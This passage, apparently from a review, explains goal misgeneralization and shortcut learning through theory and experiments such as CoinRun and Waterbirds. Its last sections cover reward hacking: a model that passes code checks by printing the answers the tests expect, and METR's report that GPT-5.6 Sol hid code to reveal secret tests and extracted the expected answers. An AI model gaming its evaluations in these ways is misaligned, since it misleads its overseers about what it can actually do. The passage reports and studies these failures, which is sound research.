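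They also consider a system that has acquired a proxy goal, such as maximising its own measure of health instead of the biomarker its developers chose. If its measure also indicates health at least 90% of the time when the biomarker does, the system might consider treatment 1 worse by up to 0.64 instead of 0.4. If the observer has no information about how the two measures are related, the limit is 1 and training behaviour rules out nothing. The bounds for a proxy goal are therefore only as tight as the observer's information about the proxy allows, and that information is often missing.

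### Two goals with the same optimal behaviour

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the goal itself is unknown. They consider how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check.

They compare the training objective U with another possible goal Ũ. A training environment is ambiguous between the two if both goals have the same optimal policies under every distribution used in training. They call this goal-environment ambiguity. The warehouse where the red box is always on the left shelf is one example.

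Lemma 1 adds two conditions. First, U and Ũ diverge substantially, meaning that under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. Second, training may return any agent that behaves optimally for U under all the training distributions. Training may therefore return an agent that pursues Ũ competently under the new distribution but does badly on U, which is goal misgeneralization.

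The proof takes an agent that behaves optimally for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so training may return this agent. Under the new distribution, it is still optimal for Ũ and therefore performs very poorly on U.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to an AI system that checks computer code. A human engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and the system earns a reward when its answer matches the label. The engineer is always right in training, so the goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" lead to the same answers and earn the same reward. The developers later give the system code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A system with the first goal answers "incorrect" if it can find the flaw, while a system with the second answers "correct" even if it has found the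 flaw.

Held-out snippets that the engineer can judge correctly don't separate the two goals either. A better engineer would help only with the flaws they can find.

The problem is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 3% of the snippets, always because of the same kind of flaw. A system that reports the truth then earns a reward on 97% of the snippets, while one that predicts the engineer's judgement earns it on all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that under these conditions every fully capable agent predicts the evaluator instead of answering honestly. This is like the cow-and-camel example in which the background rule had the higher held-out score. If the mistakes are random and the system cannot predict them, honest answers may still earn the most reward.

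The definition of ambiguity is strict. The two goals no longer have the same optimal policies if they call for different answers on even one snippet that can occur in training, provided the reward reflects the intended answer. But real systems are rarely optimal. If one in a thousand snippets is of this kind, a system with the wrong goal loses at most a thousandth of the average reward, by the same reasoning that limited the difference between two classifiers. Training may not correct such a small loss, and a held-out score may not reveal it.

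### Is training indifferent between the goals?

Lemma 1 depends heavily on the assumption that training may return any agent that is optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may return either. A strategy that continues training until the agent reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between an agent that reaches that level and one that doesn't, but this requirement does not help choose between two agents that both reach it.

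Real training procedures have an inductive bias that favours some goals over others. The lemma contains no probabilities, so it applies whether the wrong goal would emerge once in a million training runs or almost every time. It shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee the intended goal, but it is not by itself a reason to expect the wrong one.

The assumption is easier to defend because it refers to what the developers know. A procedure might always favour the intended goal, but developers cannot rely on this without evidence. The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that no training strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. But the proof covers only strategies that are indifferent in the defined sense, so a strategy with a known and reliable bias towards honesty would be an exception.

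If training favours one of the goals, the lemma does not determine which one. In the code example, either could plausibly be simpler. Predicting the engineer may require understanding the code and knowing what the engineer would miss, which seems harder than reporting the truth. But if the engineer relies on tidy formatting and a few standard tests, those may be much easier to learn than correctness. Which goal is simpler depends on the evaluator, the data and what the system learned before.

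Developers can also try to remove the ambiguity by planting subtle flaws in some of the code and rewarding the system according to what they know about those flaws, instead of asking the engineer. This separates the two goals on that code, though another pair of goals may still lead to the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that uses interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. Such feedback could favour one agent over another even when they behave identically in training.

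### What if there is no goal?

These arguments assume that an agent has one goal that stays the same when its environment changes. A trained network might instead have a collection of habits. The warehouse robot could turn left at the end of an aisle because turning left worked in training, without choosing its movements to reach anything. In that case, the question of which goal it learned would have no correct answer.

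Inverse reinforcement learning has a formal version of this problem. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is equally good, so a constant reward fits any behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward. They therefore claim to identify the reward only for agents that prefer some states to others. We have to assume that an agent has such preferences, because its behaviour cannot prove that it does.

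One reply is that the question can be about behaviour alone. Bellot and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever happens inside a bear's head. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues intend their causal models to track an agent's decisions, not to describe how it works internally. Friedl and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization by what an agent does under new distributions.

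In practice, developers need to know how the code checker answers when the code has a flaw that the engineer would miss. They can test this without deciding whether the system really has a goal. Researchers took this approach with CoinRun, a video game, by moving the coin that agents had learned to reach.

If the warehouse robot goes smoothly to the left shelf in 97 of 100 runs with the red box on the right, "fetch the box on the left" is a good description of its behaviour. If it goes left about half the time, with no pattern anyone can find, neither that goal nor "fetch the red box" describes its behaviour well, and goal misgeneralization is the wrong diagnosis. The developers would still learn that the robot does not reliably fetch the red box.

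We can always invent a reward afterwards that fits whatever the robot did, such as a reward for making exactly those movements. Attributing a goal to it is useful only if the goal also predicts what the robot will do in new cases where possible goals conflict, such as a room where the red box is on the floor and both shelves are empty.

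## Experiments with planted cues

We cannot tell from the theory which rule a real network learns when a cue and the intended concept both fit the training pool. To find out, researchers plant a cue, such as a colour or a background, in the training examples so that it matches the label in a known share of them. That share is the strength of the cue. They then train a model in the usual way and score it on two sets of examples. In the first, the cue has the same strength as in training, as it would in a random holdout. In the second, most or all of the examples are conflict cases.

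A good experiment also has a control, such as a model trained on the same examples without the cue. If the control learns the concept, the task was not too hard, and the cue is the likely reason for the main model's failure on the conflict cases. The star-and-moon experiment used this design on a small scale, with a cue strength of 100%.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, coloured MNIST's handwritten digits red or green. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. The colour matched the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

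A network trained in the usual way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A control network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the maximum of 75%.

The 87.4% cannot be a held-out score. Let m be the share of images in which the colour matches the label, and p the share of disagreements between colour and digit in which the network follows the digit. If it reads the digits correctly, its accuracy on fresh images is

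accuracy = m + p(0.75 − m).

Across the two training environments m averages 0.85, so accuracy on fresh images is at most 85%, and the remaining 2.4 points of training accuracy must come from memorised labels. In the test environment m is 0.1, and a score of 17.1% implies that p is about 0.11. With that value of p and m at 0.85, the formula gives about 84% on a random holdout, at least nine points higher than any model that ignores colour would score.

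The formula also explains why the network learned colour. Whenever m is above 0.75, accuracy falls as p rises, so training favours a network that ignores the digit. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In this version, ordinary training finds a rule that is wrong 90% of the time once the colour link is reversed, which is the case p = 0.

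Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a training method that looks for a rule that works equally well in both training environments. It scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment. Developers who compared only the scores in the training environments would have rejected it.

### Waterbirds

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so training rewards a network for following colour. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested a weaker cue. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto pictures of water or land, and trained networks to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. The background matched the kind of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

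The test set had equal numbers of each kind of bird on water and on land, which gave Sagawa and colleagues enough conflict cases to measure. They scored the four combinations of bird and background separately. The lowest score is the worst-group accuracy. They also averaged the four scores, weighting each by its group's share of the training pool, to estimate accuracy on a random holdout.

The table gives both scores for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network that started from pretrained weights. Worst-group training reduces the error on whichever group has the highest error, and it requires a background label for every training picture.

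| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits every training picture | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group, until it fits every training picture | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, with a strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
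| Worst-group, one pass through the data | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The averages are all within about four points of each other, while the worst-group scores range from 6.7% to 86.0%. Developers who chose by average accuracy would pick the first model over the fifth, gaining 0.7 points on average but losing almost 25 on the worst group. The last three rows also serve as a control, because they show that the same network can learn from the same pictures to recognise most birds on the wrong background.

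The average barely changes because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the pool. A random fifth of the pool would contain about 11 of them, so an estimate of 60% for that group could be off by nearly 30 points.

The first model had correctly classified all 56 training exceptions. It evidently fitted many of them individually without learning a rule that works on new ones, a behaviour Nagarajan and colleagues described for simple classifiers. It still classified 60% of its worst group correctly, so it was using more than the background.

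The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on the details of training. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% average accuracy and 70.7% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training. Researchers still use both datasets to compare training methods. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses them and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the errors in earlier results.

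### Which cue wins when several would do

A model may rely on the background instead of the bird partly because the background is easier to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) isolated this effect in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building data in which several features predict the label but differ in complexity.

In one dataset, each image stacks a handwritten digit with a small colour photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. Four kinds of image network reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits but did not change when they replaced the photographs. Yet one of these networks had reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the networks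 were able to learn from that half.

Shah and colleagues also defined simplicity precisely. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in seven bands needs six.

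Shah and colleagues used this definition to test whether a network would prefer a simple feature even if it was less accurate. The data had one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and 49 seven-band features that each allowed 100%. Small networks trained on all 50 features scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature, accuracy dropped to about 50%, so the networks had not used the other 49. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without the simple feature.

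Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered the networks' accuracy by about five percentage points even on ordinary test data. The networks had fitted at least 98% of the training examples, including most of those that the simple feature could not classify. Choosing training settings by validation accuracy did not fix the problem. A developer who knew that 100% was possible would have noticed something wrong, but on a real task, where nobody knows the best possible score, 95% might look like a success.

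This is evidence against the hope that a preference for simple rules will favour the intended concept, but only where the cue is simpler than the concept. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that misleading features tend to be simple, which is hard to check on natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition.

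### Texture and shape

The experimenters in these studies planted a cue and chose how often it matched the label and how easy it was to learn. Their results prove that a random holdout can fail to reveal a cue that a network relies on. They don't show how often natural data contain such a cue, and planted cues may be unusually easy to learn. A uniform red or green tint is much easier to detect than a subtle difference between two hospitals' scanners.

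The experimenter's choices can determine which rule is most accurate. If Arjovsky and colleagues had flipped 5% of the labels instead of 25%, the digit would have predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the colour 85%, so the most accurate rule would have followed the digit. The experiments of Shah and colleagues show that networks do not always learn the most accurate rule, so a network might still not have learned this one.

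Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by planting only the conflict between cues. They tested whether networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, recognised objects by shape or by surface texture.

No experimenter set how strong a cue texture is in ImageNet, but its strength can be roughly measured. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels has no access to an object's outline, yet its top five predictions included the right category for 70.0% of the validation images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9% on the same measure, and its first prediction was right for 76.1% of the images.

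To make images whose shape and texture conflict, Geirhos and colleagues used software that redraws one picture in the style of another, so that a cat's outline might be filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four networks in the study could classify when shown separately. Among answers that matched either the texture or the shape, the share that matched the texture was 77.9% for ResNet-50, 82.8% for VGG-16, 68.8% for GoogLeNet and 57.1% for AlexNet. Human participants, who were free to answer either way, chose the shape 95.9% of the time.

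These shares exclude answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. The shares come from image networks from 2012 to 2015, so they don't measure current ones.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture uninformative. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape in 81% of the conflict cases, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Its first-guess accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2%, so choosing between the two by the usual validation score would select the network that relies on texture.

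Whether that network made a mistake depends on the intended concept. Fur and feathers do help identify animals, and a developer who only wants to sort ordinary photographs has good reason to use them. Texture is a shortcut if the developer wants the system to label objects as people do, including in drawings or on unusual surfaces. The validation score of 76.1% is compatible with both aims, and only the conflict images show how closely the network's labels match people's when texture and shape disagree.

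### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An experimenter can also choose the law that generates all the data and then test whether an accurate model has learned it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting stars according to Newton's laws. They used data from 10 million simulated solar systems to train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones.

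On held-out solar systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would already give an R² of about 0.998. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's, and the transformer also accurately predicted positions 100 steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics by training copies of it on new tasks. Under Newton's laws, the next position in an orbit depends only on the state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They created 100 small datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of this state, and trained one copy on each. They then compared the copies' answers for other orbits. If the model organised orbits by their Newtonian state, the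 copies should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. They often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different states.

Another of these tasks was to predict the strength of gravity. Vafa and colleagues then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. As a control, they used a simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar known cases. From its predictions, the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

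The control's task was easier because it received masses and velocities that the transformer had to infer from positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried an easier version of the task, with only two bodies and some known forces from every orbit. The result was still a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

One can object that predicting orbits did not require the transformer to learn about forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that fits ellipses can predict positions very well. The simulation ignored the pull of planets on one another, so every planet's path around its star was an exact ellipse, and a near-perfect score on such orbits cannot show whether the model learned Kepler's description or Newton's. The extra tasks show that the model had not organised its predictions around Newton's laws, but not that it predicts orbits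 badly. Showing that would take a different test, for example on planets heavy enough to disturb each other.

The same paper has a clearer example of a model learning only what it needed to score well. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on transcripts of the board game Othello, and the networks' predicted next moves were nearly always legal. They then trained some of the networks further to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but many still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A network that confuses two such boards can still predict a legal move, so the next-move test doesn't reveal the confusion. On new tasks, all five types treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike than boards with different legal moves.

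### Why the transformer learned ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit result to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's codes still gave only a rough map of space, with an R² of about 0.86 between the true coordinates and the best linear estimate from the codes. They argue that a model cannot compute a force that depends on distance without a better map.

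They fixed this by giving a new transformer the coordinates directly. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The new model predicted orbits well, but what it represented internally depended on how many past positions it was given. They measured this with linear probes, which estimate a chosen quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity.

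With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The pattern reversed with only two positions, where R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues chose two because, over short time steps, Newton's laws determine the next position from the current and previous ones.

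The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Someone who wanted Newton's law but selected models by prediction error would therefore have chosen the network that fits ellipses. The data came from the same law in both cases, and a design choice by people who already knew that law led the other network to represent the force.

This evidence is limited because a probe can show that a network contains certain information but not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also gave the central star the same mass in every orbit, so the force on a planet of a given mass depended only on its position. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied and could not be inferred from two positions, so restricting the network to two positions would not work there without further changes.

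### Larger and pretrained models

These experiments give only indirect evidence on whether larger models, or models pretrained on broader data, rely less on planted cues. The Waterbirds network was pretrained and still scored 60.0% on its worst group. Shah and colleagues widened a network to 2,000 units and gave it 249 complex features alongside one simple feature, but it still used only the simple one. When Liu and colleagues studied how networks learn a map of positions, more data helped up to a point, enlarging the codes beyond a small size did little, and using fewer bins helped much more.

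None of these studies keeps the cue fixed and varies only the amount of pretraining, so they cannot show how much pretraining reduces reliance on the cue. A broadly pretrained model may have seen many cows on beaches before it is trained on a pool of images where every cow stands on grass. Those earlier examples could teach it to recognize cows by shape rather than background. But further training on the pool still rewards any use of the background that improves the score.

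Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of gravity at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. The prompt described the gravity values only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. Because the masses do not change within a solar system, a model could have used the inverse-square law to calculate every missing value from a single known one. All three models had trained on text that explains this law. The test therefore suggests that they failed to apply it without being told that the values were forces, but five solar systems are too few to say much about language models in general.

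## Experiments on the goals of game agents and language models

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. At the time, researchers commonly trained and tested game agents in the same environments, so a high score could reflect memorised moves. CoinRun can generate as many new levels as researchers want, which makes it easy to test agents on levels they weren't trained on. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit even to surprisingly large sets of training levels.

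Separate test levels reveal overfitting to the training levels. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training and test level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used the game to test which of these goals an agent learns. They expanded their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in a 2022 version that adopted the term "goal misgeneralization". As far as they knew, they were the first to demonstrate this failure in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

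An agent was trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward only for reaching a coin. It reliably reached the coin in its usual place. When the coin was moved to random places that the agent could still reach, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, picking it up only by chance along the way.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *CoinRun*, measured how often this happens. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This is weak evidence that the agent had partly learned to look for the coin, because a simple script that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was good at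 avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

A replication at DeepMind, led by Rohin Shah (not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments), used a different control. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with another learning algorithm and ten random seeds, then made the coin invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, so they must have been hitting it by accident.

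### How many moved coins does it take?

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Moving it in just 2% of training levels cut these failures to roughly a third.

This is a large effect for such a small change in reward. By Armstrong's figures, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of the levels where it has moved. If those are 2% of all levels, the agent misses the coin in only 0.8% of all levels. On a random held-out set from this mixture, it would therefore score within one percentage point of an otherwise identical agent that always finds the coin. Conflict cases that hardly affect a test average can evidently still change what an agent learns, at least over 200 million steps of training.

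Rohin Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. This is encouraging because the developers didn't have to cover every position that might come up later, although they did have to know to vary the position.

A few training levels where the proxy goal conflicts with the intended one may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) scale the reward so that an agent earns between 0 and 1 on each level. Suppose that pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward on only a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then averages at most α less than the best possible reward. If training accepts any agent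 within ε of the best possible reward, and α is no larger than ε, it may return this agent.

If such levels make up a share β of those the agent encounters in use, and it loses more than C on each, its average loss is more than βC. With α at 2%, ε at 3%, β at 90% and C at 0.8, an agent that was within two points of perfect in training would lose more than 72% of the maximum reward in use. Like the earlier results on ambiguous goals, the theorem shows that training may produce such an agent, but not that it usually does.

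The same paper proposes a way to find the missing conflict cases automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the reward it earns and the most any agent could earn there. Suppose a simulated mouse always runs to the corner of a maze where the cheese usually is. Its regret is zero when the cheese is in that corner and high when it isn't. A program that searches for levels with high regret will therefore keep finding levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

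Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments with simple mazes, training on randomly sampled levels led to goal misgeneralization. Current regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases. Developers using these methods don't have to guess the proxy goal in advance, but they must be able to generate levels where it conflicts with the intended goal and reward the agent correctly on those levels.

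### Other proxies in other games

Koch and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. In one experiment, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When it was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They suspect that agents in both games learned to pursue a position because they could do so with a simple rule, such as moving as far right as possible.

A second maze experiment ruled out this explanation by putting the target, a yellow gem, in a random place in each training maze. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, and the expanded version of the study reports that it preferred colour to shape in 89% of 102 runs. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. Whether the result counts as a failure therefore depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to collect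 gems or yellow objects.

In the third game, the agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

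Agents were never rewarded for keys alone, so the proxy was a means to the intended goal. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such a proxy because it gives more frequent signs of progress than the reward does.

### Did the CoinRun agent have a goal?

The agents in these experiments have two parts, an actor and a critic, which share most of one neural network. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor. In the expanded version of their study, Koch and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

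They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there or come back. But the actor kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

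The critic thus fits the description "get to the wall," and the actor "keep moving right." No ordinary level can distinguish the two, because the wall stops an agent that keeps moving right. "Keep moving right" could equally be called a habit, though moving right past monsters and pits takes considerable skill.

Koch and colleagues also tried a formal method for distinguishing goals from habits. It compares how well two hypotheses explain a path through a grid. One is that an agent is heading for a particular square, and the other is that a device is responding in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the target's former square came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

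Koch and colleagues generated these paths artificially to resemble different kinds of failure, so the result supports the method but does not classify the CoinRun agent. The method also needs a list of possible goals, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

The agent may not even have registered the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for help when it was unusually uncertain about its next move. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin mid-level. Asking for help at random moments worked better.

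To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help. One received the raw image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal summary of the image. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the summary doesn't capture whether the coin is present. But this evidence is indirect, and when Koch and colleagues mapped which parts of the image affected the critic, the coin sometimes stood out.

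If the agent cannot detect the coin, the standard example of goal misgeneralization is less clear. Rohin Shah and colleagues use the term only for a model that is still capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training or prompting would make it do the task well. The quick improvement with a few moved coins does not show that the original agent had this capability, because the improved agents saw moved coins throughout training rather than in a little extra training afterward.

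### An attempt to solve CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without giving it any rewards in the new levels. They first trained it on ordinary levels. The agent then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, while the system recorded images from the first 50 time steps of each. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin.

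They then tested two versions. In the first, the agent trained to maximise the average of the two hypothetical rewards and got the coin in 65.42% of new levels. In the second, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with that hypothesis as its reward and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. In the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall, this agent went back for the coin.

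This is an improvement on 59.13%, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. The method also needed levels in which the coin had moved, though nobody had labelled them. The person had to make only one choice because the algorithm had already reduced the possible goals to two. The person could not have chosen between them using ordinary levels, because every image of the agent at the end of the level would also have shown it at the coin.

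### Longer runs, bad guides and needless questions

The other examples from Rohin Shah and colleagues involve changes that developers might not recognise as a new kind of test. In one grid game, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable. An agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in 200-step games even after it had destroyed all the monsters, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the long games. An agent trained on 100-step games did not have this problem. Testing the first agent on more 25-step games would not have revealed the failure, because the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying all the monsters, which usually took more than 25 steps.

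Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent still followed it. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its input included each penalty it received. Nobody had designed this agent to fail, but in most of the other examples the researchers deliberately set up conditions that would produce goal misgeneralization, and they say such examples provide little evidence about how common it is.

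They also found a case in a language model, Gopher (280 billion parameters), without training it further. Their prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for the value of each before it answered. On new expressions with one or three unknowns, it asked the right number of questions. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

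The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". More expressions with two unknowns could not distinguish these rules. Shah and colleagues treat the second as a goal because they too define goals by behaviour. But asking a question first is also a natural habit to pick up from ten dialogues that all begin that way. The experiment does not test whether the model would make any effort to ask one.

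### What is held out from a language model?

Current language models have more than one training distribution. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They usually also apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes training methods that use feedback from humans, from another AI system, and from automatic checkers for mathematics and code.

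A test may be held out from one stage of training but not from another. For example, developers can keep a programming problem out of reinforcement learning even though its solution was in the pretraining text. Even a problem that is new at every stage may come with familiar instructions, tools and time limits. Scores on a random sample of tasks held out from reinforcement learning estimate how well the model does on that kind of task under those conditions, but not how it behaves in a conversation or over several days with access to a company's files.

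The grader is part of the training distribution, as labels are for a classifier. Suppose an automatic checker accepts any program that passes a set of tests, and a model has learned to find out what the tests expect and print those answers. The model solves 60% of tasks properly and passes another 25% by this trick. If the held-out tasks use the same kind of checker, its expected score is 85%. With a larger test set, developers could estimate the 85% more precisely, but the score still wouldn't show that the model solved only 60% of tasks properly. If they chose models by this score, they would prefer this one to a model that solved 75% of tasks properly and never cheated.

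Exploiting a flawed reward differs from the problem in CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent pursued something else. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two by the model's score on the reward, which is high when the model exploits a flawed reward and low when a misgeneralized goal conflicts with the intended one. Friedl and colleagues' code checker, which learned to predict a fallible engineer's approval, exploits a flawed reward if the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training.

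It can be hard to tell whether a real model's bad behavior comes from goal misgeneralization or from a reward that encouraged it. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained mostly on innocent questions, where being informative was always right, and then answered harmful ones the same way. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the advice on stealing, the model did what its reward encouraged, which is not goal misgeneralization.

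METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat exploits. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It counts a strategy as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or if the task forbids it. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

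| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

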